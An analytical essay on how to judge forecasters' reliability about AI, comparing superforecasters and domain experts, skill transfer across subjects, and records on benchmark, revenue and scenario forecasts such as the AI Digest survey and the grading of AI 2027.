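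On the same reading, the experts did not do too badly on the benchmarks. A forecast whose median was exactly right would give 50%, and they gave 43.5% on QuALITY. The MATH and MMLU results fell in roughly the top quarter of their probability distributions, which should happen fairly often to a good forecaster. Their IMO forecast was much worse. The superforecasters' figures are harder to excuse, because three of the four outcomes fell in the top tenth of their distributions.

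An earlier contest gives some reason to think that forecasters' trouble with benchmarks was more than bad luck. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for June 2022 on the platform Hypermind. The forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt recalls that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. His recollection is only an anecdote about the experts, but it weakens the idea that knowing the field was enough to get such questions right. The contest's evidence also overlaps with the tournament's, since they share two benchmarks.

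### What made the experts better?

Knowledge of AI is only one possible explanation for the experts' better forecasts about it. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about advanced AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement may have expected rapid progress whatever their technical knowledge. The successful type could then be "forecasts by people from a community that expected fast AI progress", which includes forecasts by many people who are not domain experts and leaves out forecasts by many who are.

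The results on climate technology suggest a different explanation, because there both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes, roughly 30 times as much, and the median expert 600,000, or 60 times as much. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

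On all six of these questions, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, which moved quickly, and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, which moved slowly. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it. If so, part of the experts' lead on AI came from a general optimism that happened to be right about AI, and they would lose the lead if AI progress slowed.

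These climate figures are medians, so we can't multiply them together with the AI probabilities. They show which group was closer, but not how surprised either group should have been. Still, they suggest that "technology" is a poor question type for comparing the two groups. Someone who combined the AI and climate questions might find a tie, and would miss that each group had done better on one of the subjects.

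### Comparison with simple rules

The choice of type also determines how good the participants look next to a rule that requires no judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters lost to the no-change rule across the resolved questions and also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend.

Many of these questions concerned unlikely events, which favor a rule that always says no. Suppose a tournament has 20 unrelated questions, each about an event with a 3% chance, and one forecaster knows this and says 3% every time. There is a 54% chance that none of the events happens, since 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54. In that case, a rule that gives every event 0% gets a perfect score and beats the forecaster. The forecaster comes out ahead only if at least one event happens. Losing to the rule on a short record of rare events is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is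 unreliable.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, far more than the 0.18 between the best and worst groups. A reader who had to use the whole tournament as the question type would therefore have gained more by combining everyone's forecasts than by working out whom to trust. But there is only weak evidence that even the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

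The no-change rule's advantage also disappears on AI benchmarks, where the participants at least expected some progress.

### What depends on the type

Whether superforecasters or domain experts did better depends on the question type. The two groups were level on the tournament as a whole, but the experts were more accurate on the four AI questions and the superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture. This is a weaker result than the invented case of A and B, where the overall winner loses on AI, because neither group won the tournament overall. These are also group results, so a superforecaster who expected rapid AI progress may have done better on the AI questions than most of the experts.

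Some findings hold for both groups. Both underestimated AI progress, so a reader who switched from superforecasters to experts in 2022 would have made smaller mistakes about AI but still expected too little progress. Both were also much more accurate than the public over the full set of resolved questions, by a margin about ten times as large as the one between the tournament's own groups.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and it will change which questions count as "AI" in this tournament. It includes research spending, labor force participation in rich countries, and the contribution of software and information services to the US economy. Someone who was good at predicting MMLU scores may have no advantage on these.

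The batch also includes a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of AI, will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the outcome will favor the experts by nine to one, a larger ratio than on any of the four AI questions so far. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to one, which would barely offset their record on benchmarks.

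## Does skill at forecasting in general, or at forecasting technology, carry over to AI?

The choice of question type would matter less if good forecasters were good at every type of question. A reader could then judge someone's AI forecasts by their record on elections and oil prices, where many questions have resolved. Whether that is sensible depends on transfer, which is how well accuracy on one type of question predicts accuracy on another.

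Transfer of skill is easy to confuse with the difficulty of the questions. Here are invented Brier scores for three forecasters on geopolitics, with two possible sets of scores on AI.

| Forecaster | Geopolitics | AI, same order | AI, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Both AI columns average 0.35, so in either case the group does much worse on AI than on geopolitics. But a reader who picks P for her geopolitical record gets the best of the three AI forecasters in one case and the worst in the other, and we can't tell from the average which case we are in. Even if the order carries over, so that P is the best of the three to ask, she is still not reliable, because her 0.30 on AI is worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time.

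### What the Good Judgment Project measured

Claims about general forecasting skill usually go back to the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers the project's forecasts from September 2011 to April 2013, when 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. The questions included whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011 and whether the price of Brent crude oil futures would exceed $115 a barrel.

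Individual accuracy was surprisingly consistent over the two years, which counts against skeptics who put success on such questions down to luck.

The study also found that the accurate forecasters did better on tests of reasoning, were more open-minded, spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more often. Training in probability and working in a team helped too. All of this should be useful for forecasting AI, but the accurate forecasters also knew more about politics, which may not be useful. On the Palestinian question, someone who had only read the headlines might have seen a majority in favor and expected quick recognition, while someone who knew the UN would have known the many ways to delay a vote. The equivalent for AI might be knowing whether a benchmark's rules allow a system several attempts at each problem.

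These tournaments measured something narrower than skill at forecasting in general. Their questions were about world affairs, and part of the skill was knowledge of world affairs.

*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that the superforecasters came from fields as different as law, pharmacy and photography, and that none were subject-matter experts, because the tournaments covered too many topics for anyone to master. A pharmacist who forecasts well about both oil prices and the UN is probably good at finding out what she needs to know, and she could do the same for AI. This makes some transfer likely, but it doesn't show how much, or whether an afternoon of reading about AI would help her as much as an afternoon of reading about the UN.

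### Laboratory tests of good judgment

Mellers and colleagues (2017) used laboratory tasks to test whether people who forecast accurately also do well by other standards of judgment. They did not test superforecasters on new forecasting subjects, so the paper does not answer the question directly, despite what its title suggests.

One task tested both consistency and discrimination. Participants read, for example, that China was "likely" to take over a shoal in the South China Sea by the end of 2014, and wrote what probability they took "likely" to mean. A consistent judge gives the word much the same meaning whether the sentence is about China or an HIV vaccine. The task measured discrimination by how far apart participants placed "almost certain" and "almost impossible".

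Other tasks tested coherence, which means following the rules of probability. In a classic problem, 1% of women in a screening program have breast cancer. The test comes back positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. What is the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer?

$$\frac{0.01\times0.80}{0.01\times0.80+0.99\times0.096}\approx 0.078$$

Many people give a far higher answer, because they overlook how rare the disease is.

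The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments, and 92 undergraduates. The second had 67, 90 and 186, respectively. The superforecasters matched or beat the other groups on every standard. Mellers and colleagues concluded that good judgment may be more unified than psychologists had thought.

These results are weaker evidence about AI than they look. Someone's forecasts can be coherent but badly wrong. If she gives an AI system a 2% chance of passing a test this year and a 5% chance by the end of next year, her probabilities are consistent with each other even if the system passes next week. The paper notes that most earlier studies had found only a weak connection between coherence and accuracy, although weighting people's forecasts by their coherence does improve a group's combined forecast. The comparison also mixes selection with experience.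 The superforecasters worked in teams, while the less accurate forecasters worked alone and had no training in probability, which may explain some of the difference.

### The same AI system on different subjects

A better test would compare the same forecaster's performance across different subjects. This is hard with people, who get tired and drop out, but easy with AI systems, which can answer thousands of questions on any subject. Two studies from 2026 did this.

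In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models on questions built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 across eight disciplines. They scored each model on advances that came after its training data ended. Depending on the question, the model had to predict whether an advance would happen, which of four technical approaches would succeed, or in which month the result would appear.

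The timing score is $e^{-0.1m}$, where $m$ is the size of the error in months, so an exact answer gets 1. The table gives averages over the six models for three of the fields.

| Field | Chose the right approach (guessing gives 25%) | Timing score | Equivalent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 53.4% | 0.481 | 7 months |
| Biology | 63.5% | 0.272 | 13 months |
| Chemistry | 48.1% | 0.198 | 16 months |

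The last column shows the error that would produce the score if every forecast missed by the same amount. The models were much better at timing advances in AI than in biology, but worse at picking the approach that would work. How well they forecast AI therefore depends on whether the question is when an advance will happen or how.

Accuracy in predicting whether an advance would happen at all varied little by field, from 46.4% in materials science to 51.6% in medicine. These rates are close to chance, so there was no skill that could differ between fields.

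The models' advantage in timing AI advances may come partly from the kind of question asked rather than from the subject. Wu and colleagues took their natural-science advances from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, but took those in AI from lists of popular papers and from benchmark leaderboards. One of the biology questions asked when researchers would find two drugs that act on an opioid receptor in a particular way. GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029, and the answer was December 2025. A leaderboard question, by contrast, comes with a series of earlier scores. Part of the apparent difference between AI and biology could therefore be a difference between extending a trend and predicting a one-off discovery, so this comparison, too, doesn't separate domain from method.

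The ranking of the models also changed with the question. GPT-5.4 was best at choosing the approach, with 79.2%, and Llama 3.3 was worst, with 43.4%. On timing, Llama came first with 0.500 and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.270. This looks like the reversed column in the table of P, Q and R, but the models did not answer the same questions. Llama's training data ended in 2023 and GPT-5.4's in August 2025, so GPT-5.4's score covers only the most recent advances. Still, its dates should have been easier to hit, because they fell within a much shorter period. Someone who always named the average date would have scored 0.857 on GPT-5.4's questions and 0.578 on Llama's. (Nobody could have known the average in advance, but it gives an idea of how spread out the dates were.)

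The other study, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), asked eight models the same 287 ordinary news questions in nine domains. The models forecast from the standpoint of 1 July 2026 and could search for information published before that date. The paper reports a Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$, on which higher is better and answering 50% to everything gets 50. With full access to search, the models averaged 49.1 on culture, 49.8 on weather and 63.2 on health, which correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.26, 0.25 and 0.14.

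The same systems were clearly useful on health questions but no better than guessing on culture questions. But there were only 13 weather questions and 24 health questions. If the squared error on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.25, which is a guess, the gap of 0.12 between weather and health has a standard error of about 0.09, so luck could easily account for much of it. Using eight models doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they tend to make large errors on the same questions.

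The evidence on method is firmer, because each model answered the same questions with and without search. Searching improved accuracy in 60 of the 72 combinations of model and domain, but every model did worse with search in at least one domain. Kimi K3 gained the most overall, 5.8 points, but lost 4.8 points on geopolitics. Wang and colleagues suggest that coverage of geopolitics before the forecast date was largely commentary and competing predictions. If so, looking things up before answering is a good method when the decisive facts are already public, but a poor one when most of the available material is opinion.

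A human specialist's skill probably varies more from subject to subject than that of a language model trained on text about everything. Both studies also report averages by domain, which show how hard each domain was for the models as a group. To judge whether skill transfers, we would need to know whether the models that did best on health also did best on technology.

### Is technology one type?

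Technology forecasting seems a better category for judging AI forecasters than forecasting in general, because it is closer to AI and still has a long track record. But that record is poor, and it consists mostly of forecasts made decades ago.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of doing so. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This divides technology forecasting into two types with different track records. AI forecasting includes both, since people predict what systems will be able to do and how they will affect jobs and the economy.

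In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. Albright (2002) reviewed the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, and a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving later evaluated the book that contained the list and accepted Albright's method as reasonable.

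If "very likely" meant 90% and 45 of the 100 innovations arrived, the forecasts' Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time.

However, the panel's verdicts varied widely across the nine fields into which Albright sorted the list, such as materials, defense, and infrastructure and transportation. The forecasts about computers and communication were notably accurate. If eight in ten forecasts in some field came true, the same 90% forecasts would score 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17 there, which is quite respectable. Kahn and Wiener made the forecasts in every field, with much the same approach, so this is a human version of the experiment with AI systems. They could be called good forecasters or very poor ones, depending on the field.

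A reader can't rescue the broad type by discounting all technology forecasts for optimism, because some are too pessimistic. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that such forecasts are mostly far too optimistic, but gives wireless telephony and computers as exceptions, which did better than even some of their inventors expected. Forecasts about AI have erred in both directions. People spent decades predicting it too early, and then the forecasters of 2021 and 2022 expected too little progress on benchmarks. Discounting those later forecasts for optimism would have made them even less accurate.

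Sorting technology forecasts by method is no simpler, because the record of extending trends is mixed. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. Kurzweil relied heavily on the assumption that exponential progress would continue. But in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a rule that extended current trends did at least as well as the participants. The rule was used to forecast quantities that people already measured, a few years ahead, while Kurzweil often went much further, from trends in computing to claims about how people would live.

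The 7% figure also depends on the grader. Kurzweil judged 78% of his predictions exactly right and only 3% wrong. The two assessments may not cover the same predictions, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Loosely worded predictions leave a lot to the grader's judgment, so records from before forecasts had resolution rules are poor evidence about anybody's reliability, whatever type we choose.

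### Does knowing the field help?

If technology is too broad a category, Wise's results count against relying instead on people who know the particular technology. In his sample, accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific field.

Luu found that the futurists with relatively accurate predictions had all studied the specifics of their subjects. This is compatible with Wise's finding, though it seems to be the opposite, because Wise looked at who the forecasters were and Luu looked at how they worked. An engineer may make a careless prediction about her own field, while an outsider may spend a month studying it first.

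The best evidence that specialists can have an advantage comes from world politics. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* scores forecasts that professionals made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Its measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1.

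Specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on forecasts about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, meaning that specialists put about 3% of such pairs in the wrong order and generalists about 11%. The specialists' advantage grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. Both groups found borders harder to forecast, and even the easiest border forecasts, those five years ahead, scored only 0.86.

In these forecasts, the subject mattered more than the horizon, because 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons were more accurate than five-year forecasts about borders. People often say that expertise stops helping once forecasts go beyond a few years, which leaves out this difference between subjects.

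This offers little reassurance about forecasting AI. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, points out that both topics move slowly, and the study suggests that its questions were probably easier than those about faster-moving subjects. AI benchmarks are among the fastest-moving topics people forecast. AUC also doesn't penalize probabilities that are too low overall, one of the most common errors in AI forecasting. Someone who halves all her probabilities still ranks every pair in the same order and gets the same AUC, so a group could score 0.97 while expecting only half as many events as occur.

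### Must the record be in the literal domain?

In 2026, people who follow AI forecasting argued publicly about how much weight to give superforecasters' views on AI. One said it should be close to none. On this view, a good track record is a reason to defer to someone only if it is in the exact domain of the question, because people are often sensible about their own subject and crazy about others. Superforecasters have done badly at forecasting AI benchmarks, as their results in the tournament illustrate, and skill at geopolitics doesn't seem to make up for it.

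The principle is right to reject easy assumptions about transfer, but deciding what counts as "the literal domain" is the same problem as choosing the relevant type. For a question about FrontierMath, the domain could be FrontierMath, AI benchmarks, or AI. A strict reading would leave almost nobody with a track record, since new questions are usually about things nobody has forecast before. If the domain is all of AI, benchmark results count as evidence about AI catastrophe, which is roughly how the critic used them. But a forecaster who has learned how fast scores rise on mathematics tests could be as far outside her domain on human extinction as a superforecaster is on mathematics tests.

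Besides a track record, the critic's reasons for deferring to someone included whether they made correct arguments about the subject. The critic found the superforecasters' arguments about AI weak because they seemed to rest on low base rates for extinction from new technology, and the critic thought AI was more like a new species than an ordinary technology. Someone who had worked at a forecasting platform added that many professional forecasters there seemed unaware of the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in them.

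If that is typical, it is a fair criticism of their method, and it doesn't depend on a track record. But it is one person's experience. An opponent objected that the other reason is circular, because the critic starts from a view about how to reason about AI and marks superforecasters down for not sharing it. The critic accepted that he was judging their arguments by his own standards, and saw nothing wrong with this. That seems fair for someone deciding what to believe. It is much less useful to readers who can't follow the arguments, and track records were supposed to give those readers another way to judge.

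The opponent mainly argued that the forecasters who beat superforecasters on AI did so on particular questions, so we should check which ones before adopting their broader views. Many important AI questions involve regulation, the spread of products through the economy and technical progress at once, and nobody has a proven record on that combination. The opponent would therefore start from superforecasters' views and move towards those of the better AI forecasters, and wanted someone to work out how far to move.

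Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that AI specialists forecast better than superforecasters, and the benchmark results make her 90% confident that the specialists are better on benchmarks. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that whoever is better on benchmarks is better on long-run questions for the same reasons, and that otherwise the benchmark results have no bearing on long-run questions. Her probability that the specialists are better on long-run questions is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. If that chance is 80% instead, she gets 0.82. These numbers are invented, but they show that two people could agree about the benchmark results and still disagree about whom to trust on long-run questions, because they disagree about how likely the same reasons are to apply to both.

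Treating superforecasters' views as the default also needs a defense. If nobody has a track record on questions that combine regulation, economics and technology, superforecasters don't have one either. The default then depends on their skill at geopolitics transferring to such questions at least a little, which is what's in dispute.

Another participant thought that whether experts or superforecasters do better depends mainly on how specialized and how complex the subject is. People tend to say instead that superforecasters are good at short-term questions with clear answers, and experts at the rest. But choosing the best move in a chess game is a short-term question with a clear answer, and a chess master will obviously beat a superforecaster at it. Geopolitics is near the other end of the scale, and the participant was very unsure where long-term AI forecasts belong.

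The nuclear study supports part of this, since specialists had a clear advantage on questions whose answers anyone could check. But their advantage grew with the horizon, so horizon does matter, at least in combination with the subject. The chess example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chess master has played thousands of games and learned the result of each. Mellers and colleagues note that experts predict better where they get regular, clear feedback, and mention weather forecasters, bridge players and bookmakers. AI researchers know a specialized subject, but few of them have made hundreds of forecasts about it and seen the results. Specialized knowledge may give experts an advantage only where they have also had that kind of practice.

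### How much transfer to AI has anyone shown?

Some evidence suggests that skill at forecasting geopolitics carries over to a wider range of subjects. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had earned the title mostly on geopolitical questions, yet they matched the domain experts overall. They did worse than the experts on the AI questions, but it would be strange if none of their skill had carried over.

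These are comparisons of groups, and a group can lose on AI even if its best geopolitical forecasters are also its best AI forecasters. The study by Wu and colleagues has a similar limitation. They gave people and the model GPT-4o the same background material on 100 advances in AI, and the people did better on all three kinds of question. On whether an advance would happen, for example, people scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 52.5%. Some participants may have half-remembered the results, although they were told to skip anything they recognized. Every question was about AI, so we don't know whether the people who did best would also have done best on chemistry.

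To measure transfer, someone would have to score the same people on AI and on other subjects, then check whether those who did well on one also did well on the other. The tournament could supply some of the data, because its superforecasters had earlier records. But a score based on four related AI questions is very noisy, which would make any correlation look weaker than it is. Comparing superforecasters only with each other would also hide transfer, because they all came from the top 2% of forecasters and their earlier scores would differ little. In the same way, height seems to matter less in basketball if one looks only at professional players. A fair test would also need ordinary forecasters, including some with bad records.

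## Does accuracy on AI benchmarks show reliability about AI more broadly?

If a good record on elections and oil prices is uncertain evidence of reliability about AI, the obvious alternative is to judge AI forecasters on AI questions. In practice these are mostly questions about benchmarks, because those are the ones that have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's staff write in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that they are keen to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions like one about a coding benchmark, and to see what those panelists believe about other topics. Whether those other beliefs deserve extra weight depends on how well accuracy about benchmark scores carries over to other AI questions, such as those about revenue and public opinion.

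### Why people score forecasters on benchmarks

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to judge than forecasts of whether AI will become "useful", because a benchmark produces a number. Companies usually publish scores when they release a model, so a question about the best score in December can be answered by January.

Records on mixed questions build up much more slowly. Each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. Of the 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so after eight years a reader still can't tell whether a forecaster with this record is right 40% or 55% of the time.

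Benchmark questions are less plentiful than they look, though, because scores on different tests tend to rise together. If a forecaster's errors on $n$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

unrelated questions. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), that comes to 1.7.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

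The best evidence on transfer within AI comes from the AI Digest survey. Nearly three-quarters of its respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Five of the survey's questions were about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models, one about revenue and one about public concern. The table combines Epoch AI's results for the questions with numerical answers. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

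| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
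| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Epoch AI concludes that respondents were mostly right about benchmarks, expected about half the revenue there was, and overestimated public concern.

The contrast between benchmarks and revenue depends partly on how we measure growth. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, respondents predicted 27 of the 47 points gained, or 57%. They predicted $11.3 billion of the $25.7 billion gained in revenue, or 44%. But revenue compounds, and if we count its doublings instead, they predicted 1.8 of 2.7, or 66%, which makes the revenue forecast more accurate than the Cybench one.

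The intervals give a fairer comparison because each respondent chose how wide to make them. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the share expected from well-calibrated forecasts. For revenue and public concern together, 65% did. This supports Epoch AI's reading, but only weakly, because all 111 revenue intervals depended on a single outcome. One unusually good year for AI companies would make even a large, careful group look overconfident.

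The risk questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings, which ran from low to critical. The median forecast of a higher rating was 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion. The other three ratings all went up, so these medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Earlier in 2025, however, AI Digest had expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had changed how it tracked that risk. Without that question, the score is 0.14, which is quite good.

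### How the respondents got their answers

Many respondents who explained their revenue forecasts extended the recent trend by multiplying the current figure by two or three. Their starting figure was too low, because it was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the three companies' true total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. But revenue grew almost fivefold, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so extending the trend would have produced too low a forecast even with good data.

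According to Epoch AI, some respondents seem to have misjudged Cybench scores because they didn't extend the trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, since these might attract scrutiny. This was a mistake about how companies behave, a kind of judgment people usually associate with questions about revenue or regulation. Benchmark questions can test it too, because somebody has to run the benchmark and report the score.

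The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast is also less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among respondents who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The overall median of 40% lies between those two medians, and would have been different if AI Digest had closed the survey a month earlier.

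### Do the same people do well on both?

These results describe the forecasters as a group. To judge individuals, we would need to know whether the people who forecast benchmarks most accurately also forecast revenue most accurately, and Epoch AI doesn't report that correlation. AI Digest plotted mostly positive correlations between answers to different questions, but these show only that people who expected more of one thing tended to expect more of another.

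That pattern would make any correlation in accuracy harder to interpret. Suppose someone expects somewhat more of everything than the median respondent. She will be more accurate than the median on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, where outcomes were higher than forecast, and less accurate on SWE-bench and public concern, where they were lower. Accuracy on Cybench would then correlate positively with accuracy on revenue and negatively with accuracy on public concern, even if nobody had any skill.

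The results of three AI Futures Project staff members hint at something better than general optimism. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 on the leaderboard, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. AI Futures Project reports that they did particularly well on Cybench, which rose faster than most people expected, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than most expected. Someone who simply made high forecasts for everything would have got public concern wrong. But the three are colleagues who chose to publish their names, and each did worst on a benchmark, Vollmer on SWE-bench and the other two on RE-Bench.

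Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, has the most useful record of any single person. Her 2025 forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and somewhat too high on public concern. She did fine on OpenAI's risk ratings, but her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was little more than half the true figure.

Even so, she finished third in the survey. The median respondent said $16 billion, so her worst answer was a little better than the typical one. She is plainly an expert on this set of questions by Goldman's comparative standard, which is doing better than most people. She failed his absolute standard on revenue, as did at least half of the other respondents.

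Cotra's benchmark errors also changed direction. Her 2025 forecasts were too high. In January 2026 she forecast the longest "time horizon" that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, would report by the end of the year. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that it completes half the time. Her median was 24 hours. By early March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she thought this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. A reader who had lowered the new forecast to correct for her 2025 errors would have made it worse.

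In August she scored ten more forecasts, this time about concrete tasks. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) puts mathematics well ahead of her expectations, games a bit ahead, and video and logistics roughly on track. Several AI systems had got full marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, but none had organized a wedding for 100 guests, which she had thought unlikely in 2026. So even "what AI systems can do" covers several types of forecast, and hers were more accurate for some than for others.

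### The Metaculus tournament

An earlier contest shows how a pooled record can hide errors in opposite directions. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto (2023) compared the site's combined forecasts with those answers in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

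He found no bias across all the questions together. When he sorted them by subject, he found that forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but by an amount that chance could explain. Anyone who judged Metaculus on "AI progress" as a whole would have seen no need to raise its benchmark forecasts or lower its computing forecasts.

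Prieto is cautious about drawing the obvious conclusion that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. One of the computing questions was about a list of the fastest supercomputers, which people mostly use for numerical simulations, not AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress. These questions were nominally about AI, but it isn't obvious that someone who understood AI well should have answered them well.

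The lesson drawn from Metaculus, to raise benchmark forecasts and lower forecasts of real-world impact, also did badly in 2025. Applying it would have improved forecasts for Cybench and public concern but worsened them for SWE-bench and revenue.

### The expert panel's first result

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has produced one early result, again on a benchmark. In late 2025 its experts forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the Forecasting Research Institute says the best score for 2026 will be at least that high.

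The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but it is harder to say by how much. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a forecast of 14% amounts to about two, so four years of expected progress was equivalent to solving about three more problems.

The panel also answered questions about junior hiring, the value of AI companies and data center construction, none of which is due to resolve before the end of 2026. The benchmark questions resolve sooner, so the panel's members will first gain a reputation for their benchmark forecasts.

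### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the early part of the scenario with what happened. The overall grade in February 2026 was about 65%, where 100% would mean that the world was moving exactly as fast as the scenario.

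The scenario's separate predictions show much the same pattern as Cotra's record. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. This only weakly confirms the pattern, because the predictions cover the same year's events and the forecasters know each other and read the same things.

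The overall grade depends on how one groups the predictions, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the average is 75% and the median 84%. The researchers preferred to average within categories first, which gives 58% to 66%, because they consider computing power less central than what AI systems can do with it. That is a sensible reason, but it rests on a judgment about which questions matter, which can't be derived from the track record. Averaging within a category can also hide differences. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that a grade of 80% for company finances was the average of revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, and valuation, which was behind.

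In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. It had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, along with other old ones, so some of the rise may come from grading a different set of predictions. The largest error was now in the prediction about public concern about AI. The researchers wonder whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it did a year ago. They may be right, but a forecaster who reconsiders the measure only after a prediction fails resembles Conee and Feldman's racing expert, who waits for the result before describing the winning type of horse.

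The researchers use the grade to adjust their forecast of when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. If progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, they forecast this for mid-2027, and at 60%, for early 2028.

### "AI benchmarks" is not a stable type

Combining benchmark forecasts from several years would give a judge more data, but the tests in the 2022 tournament have little in common with those of 2026. In 2022, forecasters predicted results on school and university-style exams years ahead. In late 2024, they could forecast results on FrontierMath, where the best score rose twelvefold within two months of the benchmark's publication. Predicting exam results years ahead may require a view about the long-run pace of research, while predicting such a sudden rise may require knowing what a company is about to release.

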